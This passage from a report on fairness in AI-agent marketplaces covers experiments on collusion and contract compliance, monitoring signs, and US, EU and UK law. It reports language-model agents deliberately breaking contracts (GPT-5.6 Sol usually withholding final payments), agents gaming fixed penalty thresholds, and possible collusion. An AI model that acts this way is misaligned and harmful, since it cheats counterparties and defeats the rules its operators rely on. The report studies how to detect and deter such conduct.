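A more serious problem is that the same measures, concentration and specialisation, triggered the sanctions and determined the final score. A seller could avoid sanctions by producing a more even mix of goods, whether or not customers paid less. Profits were 16% lower than in the ungoverned market, but partly because of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two sellers leaves out much of what happens in real markets.

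The experiment tested collusion rather than fairness itself. It didn't measure how any group of customers fared or how buyers and sellers shared the surplus. A test of fairness would be harder to run, because market shares are public but surplus depends on values that only the principals know.

### Agents that agree to terms and then break them

A marketplace can include fairness promises in its contracts, such as prompt payment for suppliers or refunds for customers whose goods are missing. These promises protect the weaker side only if agents keep them.

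Sajja and Zimmermann tested this with a catering contract. A customer's agent pays in six alternate weeks, and a supplier's agent delivers food in the five weeks in between. In most versions, ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses vary at random. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles under 180 contracts and were told to maximise their own payoff. No court or platform enforced the contracts. The models' opponent here was a program that complied until the other side broke the contract and then stopped dealing.

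The table shows how often each model broke the contract first, and what share of those breaches looked deliberate.

| Model | Broke first as customer | Deliberate | Broke first as supplier | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

A program designed to comply was never the first to break a contract as a customer, and was the first in only 2.8% of contracts as a supplier. Most of the models' other breaches as suppliers were planning failures, where the agent ran out of ingredients or money, and a few came from misreading the terms. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the breaches by reading the agents' written reasoning. It couldn't classify 63 of the 162 breaches that GPT-5.6 Sol committed as a customer because there was no usable reasoning, so the 95%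 figure covers only the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. This fits the compliance condition, because the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return. Withholding the payment earned the model about 22 dollars more per contract than the complying program, or 15% more gain from trade. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 sometimes stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. The agents were better at protecting themselves from breaches than at honoring their own contracts. When the other side broke the contract first, they almost always stopped complying too, though Claude was sometimes slow to stop and lost money.

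Easier contract terms did little to reduce breaches. In the versions with random events, breaches remained common even as the chance that a careful supplier could fulfil the contract rose from 55% to 95%. Clauses that allowed substitutions, late delivery or a deduction from the next payment also made little difference. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the low compliance. This conclusion is convincing for customers, whose breaches were nearly all deliberate. But the analysis combines the models' results, and most of Gemini's breaches as a supplier were planning failures, so easier terms might still help some agents.

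Two kinds of added instruction reduced the rate at which agents were the first to break a contract from between 16% and 90% to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One was not to violate the contract unilaterally, and to plan ahead so that the agent wouldn't have to. The other was a warning that the agent might lose future contracts with the same partner if it violated this one. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes made no significant difference by itself.

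This prohibition may have worked better than the one on collusion because it was more specific. An agent can easily tell whether it has made the payment due in week 11, but it may not recognise that specialising in one good divides a market. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

When agents had both instructions, compliance lowered customers' payoffs towards those of the complying program and suppliers' payoffs well below them. Principals therefore have a reason to omit the instructions, just as they have a reason to send agents that bargain hard. A marketplace could add the instructions to every agent it hosts. For agents it doesn't host, it could hold the customer's final payment in escrow and release it on delivery, which would remove the opportunity for GPT-5.6 Sol's usual breach.

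Strict enforcement also does harm when the contract itself is bad. In a separate test, the same models negotiated their own contracts and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. About 15% of the deals left a party worse off than it would have been with no deal, mostly where random events made the outcome hard to predict. Escrow would hold the parties to those contracts too. Before anyone signs, an operator could reject terms that a supplier probably can't meet.

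### What to monitor

An operator can't audit every trade closely, but it can look for patterns across many trades.

| What to track | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| True surplus by side | One side's share grows while reported gains stay equal | Agents on that side are misreporting their limits |
| True surplus by group | The gap widens after a rule takes effect | A fairness reversal, or weaker agents in one group |
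| True surplus by group | The gap narrows and both groups gain less | Levelling down |
| Refusals and failed deals | More failures between parties whose true limits overlap | Exaggerated claims, or agents that insist on equal shares of different estimates |
| Refusals by group | More refusals for one group, with better prices for those who do trade | Sellers are avoiding customers who would count against them |
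| Price spread | The spread narrows while the average price rises | A cap on price differences is weakening competition |
| Reported values | Reports shift just after a rule changes, or bunch just past a cutoff | Agents are gaming the rule |
| Timing of sellers' changes | Prices or quantities often move together | Collusion, or a change in everyone's costs |
| Timing of broken contracts | Breaches cluster after the last delivery | Deliberate breaches, not planning failures |

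Each sign can have an innocent cause. If sellers' average reported minimum for a bicycle rises from 40 to 52 after an equal-split rule begins, bicycles may have become more valuable. Introducing the rule in some cities before others helps separate the rule's effect from a change in value. If the average rises from 40 to 43 in cities still without the rule, the rule probably accounts for about 9 of the 12-point increase.

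Even a fairly accurate warning system produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 trades are dishonest, and the system flags 80% of those but also 10% of the honest ones. It then flags 400 dishonest trades and 950 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the flags are correct. This is a good reason to start with a warning or a closer audit and reserve fines for confirmed or repeated breaches. The attestations that Xie describes could make those audits cheaper.

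Agents will learn to avoid whatever triggers a penalty, so an operator should judge the system partly by measures that don't trigger penalties. In *Institutional AI*, for example, the average price customers paid would have been a better test of success than the market shares that triggered the fines.

### Personalised prices in American law

Most of the new American law concerns prices that a firm sets using a customer's personal data. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect on 10 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), requires most firms to tell consumers when they set prices this way. It exempts insurers and other regulated financial firms. Personal data includes anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device, according to the law firm Proskauer. The law does not cover prices that change only with demand or stock, according to Duane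 Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026).

The state first sends a letter ordering the firm to stop, and can then seek fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Because the first detection brings no fine, the compliance condition implies that this process only weakly deters a firm that has never received a letter.

Other places have gone further and banned surveillance pricing. In November 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) listed bans in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle. New Jersey's covers only groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). New York City's council had just passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. If a personalised price earns a shop an extra $5, a $1,000 fine deters it only if the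 city catches more than one violation in 200.

New York State's legislature passed a wider ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the ban would stop firms from using browsing history, income or live location to set individual prices. It would still allow loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as teachers.

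Those exemptions matter for competition. In the bicycle shop example, prices stayed low because each shop could offer discounts to the other's customers. A ban that permits loyalty discounts but stops a shop from using personal data to find its rival's customers could weaken that pressure on prices. A discount open to every new customer might still be legal, depending on how regulators interpret the rules.

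### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law has required traders since 2022 to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. The planned Digital Fairness Act could go further. The European Commission's consultation on the Act covered unfair personalisation, as well as manipulative and addictive design, and the Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal creates no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a final text, which usually takes years.

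In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority has issued guidance on how existing consumer law applies to AI agents. A business is responsible for what its agent tells consumers and how it treats them, much as it is for an employee's conduct. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance doesn't set a standard for a fair bargain between two agents.

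### Who answers for an agent's deal

A person or firm is usually bound by what their agent agrees to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. So the Muse user who didn't know a buyer was coming may already have made a binding sale, if the agent acted within its permissions.

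Businesses have had little success blaming their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* concerned trades between programs. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. To judge whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs only followed fixed instructions. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chooses its particular offers.

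A principal who has to honour a bad deal may have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on their contract and whether the provider was at fault. The law on such claims is far less settled than the rule that holds the principal to the deal.

### Which laws reach trade between agents

| Law | Does it cover trade between two agents? |
|---|---|
| New York's disclosure act | Unclear if only the consumer's agent sees the notice |
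| American bans on personalised prices | Probably, if the seller uses data about the consumer behind the agent |
| EU duty to disclose personalised prices | Unclear if only the consumer's agent sees the notice |
| Digital Fairness Act | No duties yet |
| UK consumer law and guidance | It covers a business's agent dealing with consumers; a message read only by the consumer's agent is less clear |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Yes, expressly, but only on whether a contract exists |

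The rules on personalised prices leave a gap that affects people with weak agents. A seller's agent might add 10% whenever it recognises a certain cheap model. Because millions of people use that model, a regulator might decide that a buyer's use of it isn't personal data, even though the surcharge falls on people who can't afford a better agent. Similarly, if a buyer's agent reveals its principal's budget and the seller's agent raises the price, a court would have to decide whether that is personalised pricing or ordinary haggling.

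Consumer-pricing laws also do little to protect businesses whose agents trade with each other, and none of the laws in the table requires an equal split of the surplus. An operator that wants an equal split has to require it in the marketplace's terms of use, which bind the principals as a contract, and pay for the audits itself.
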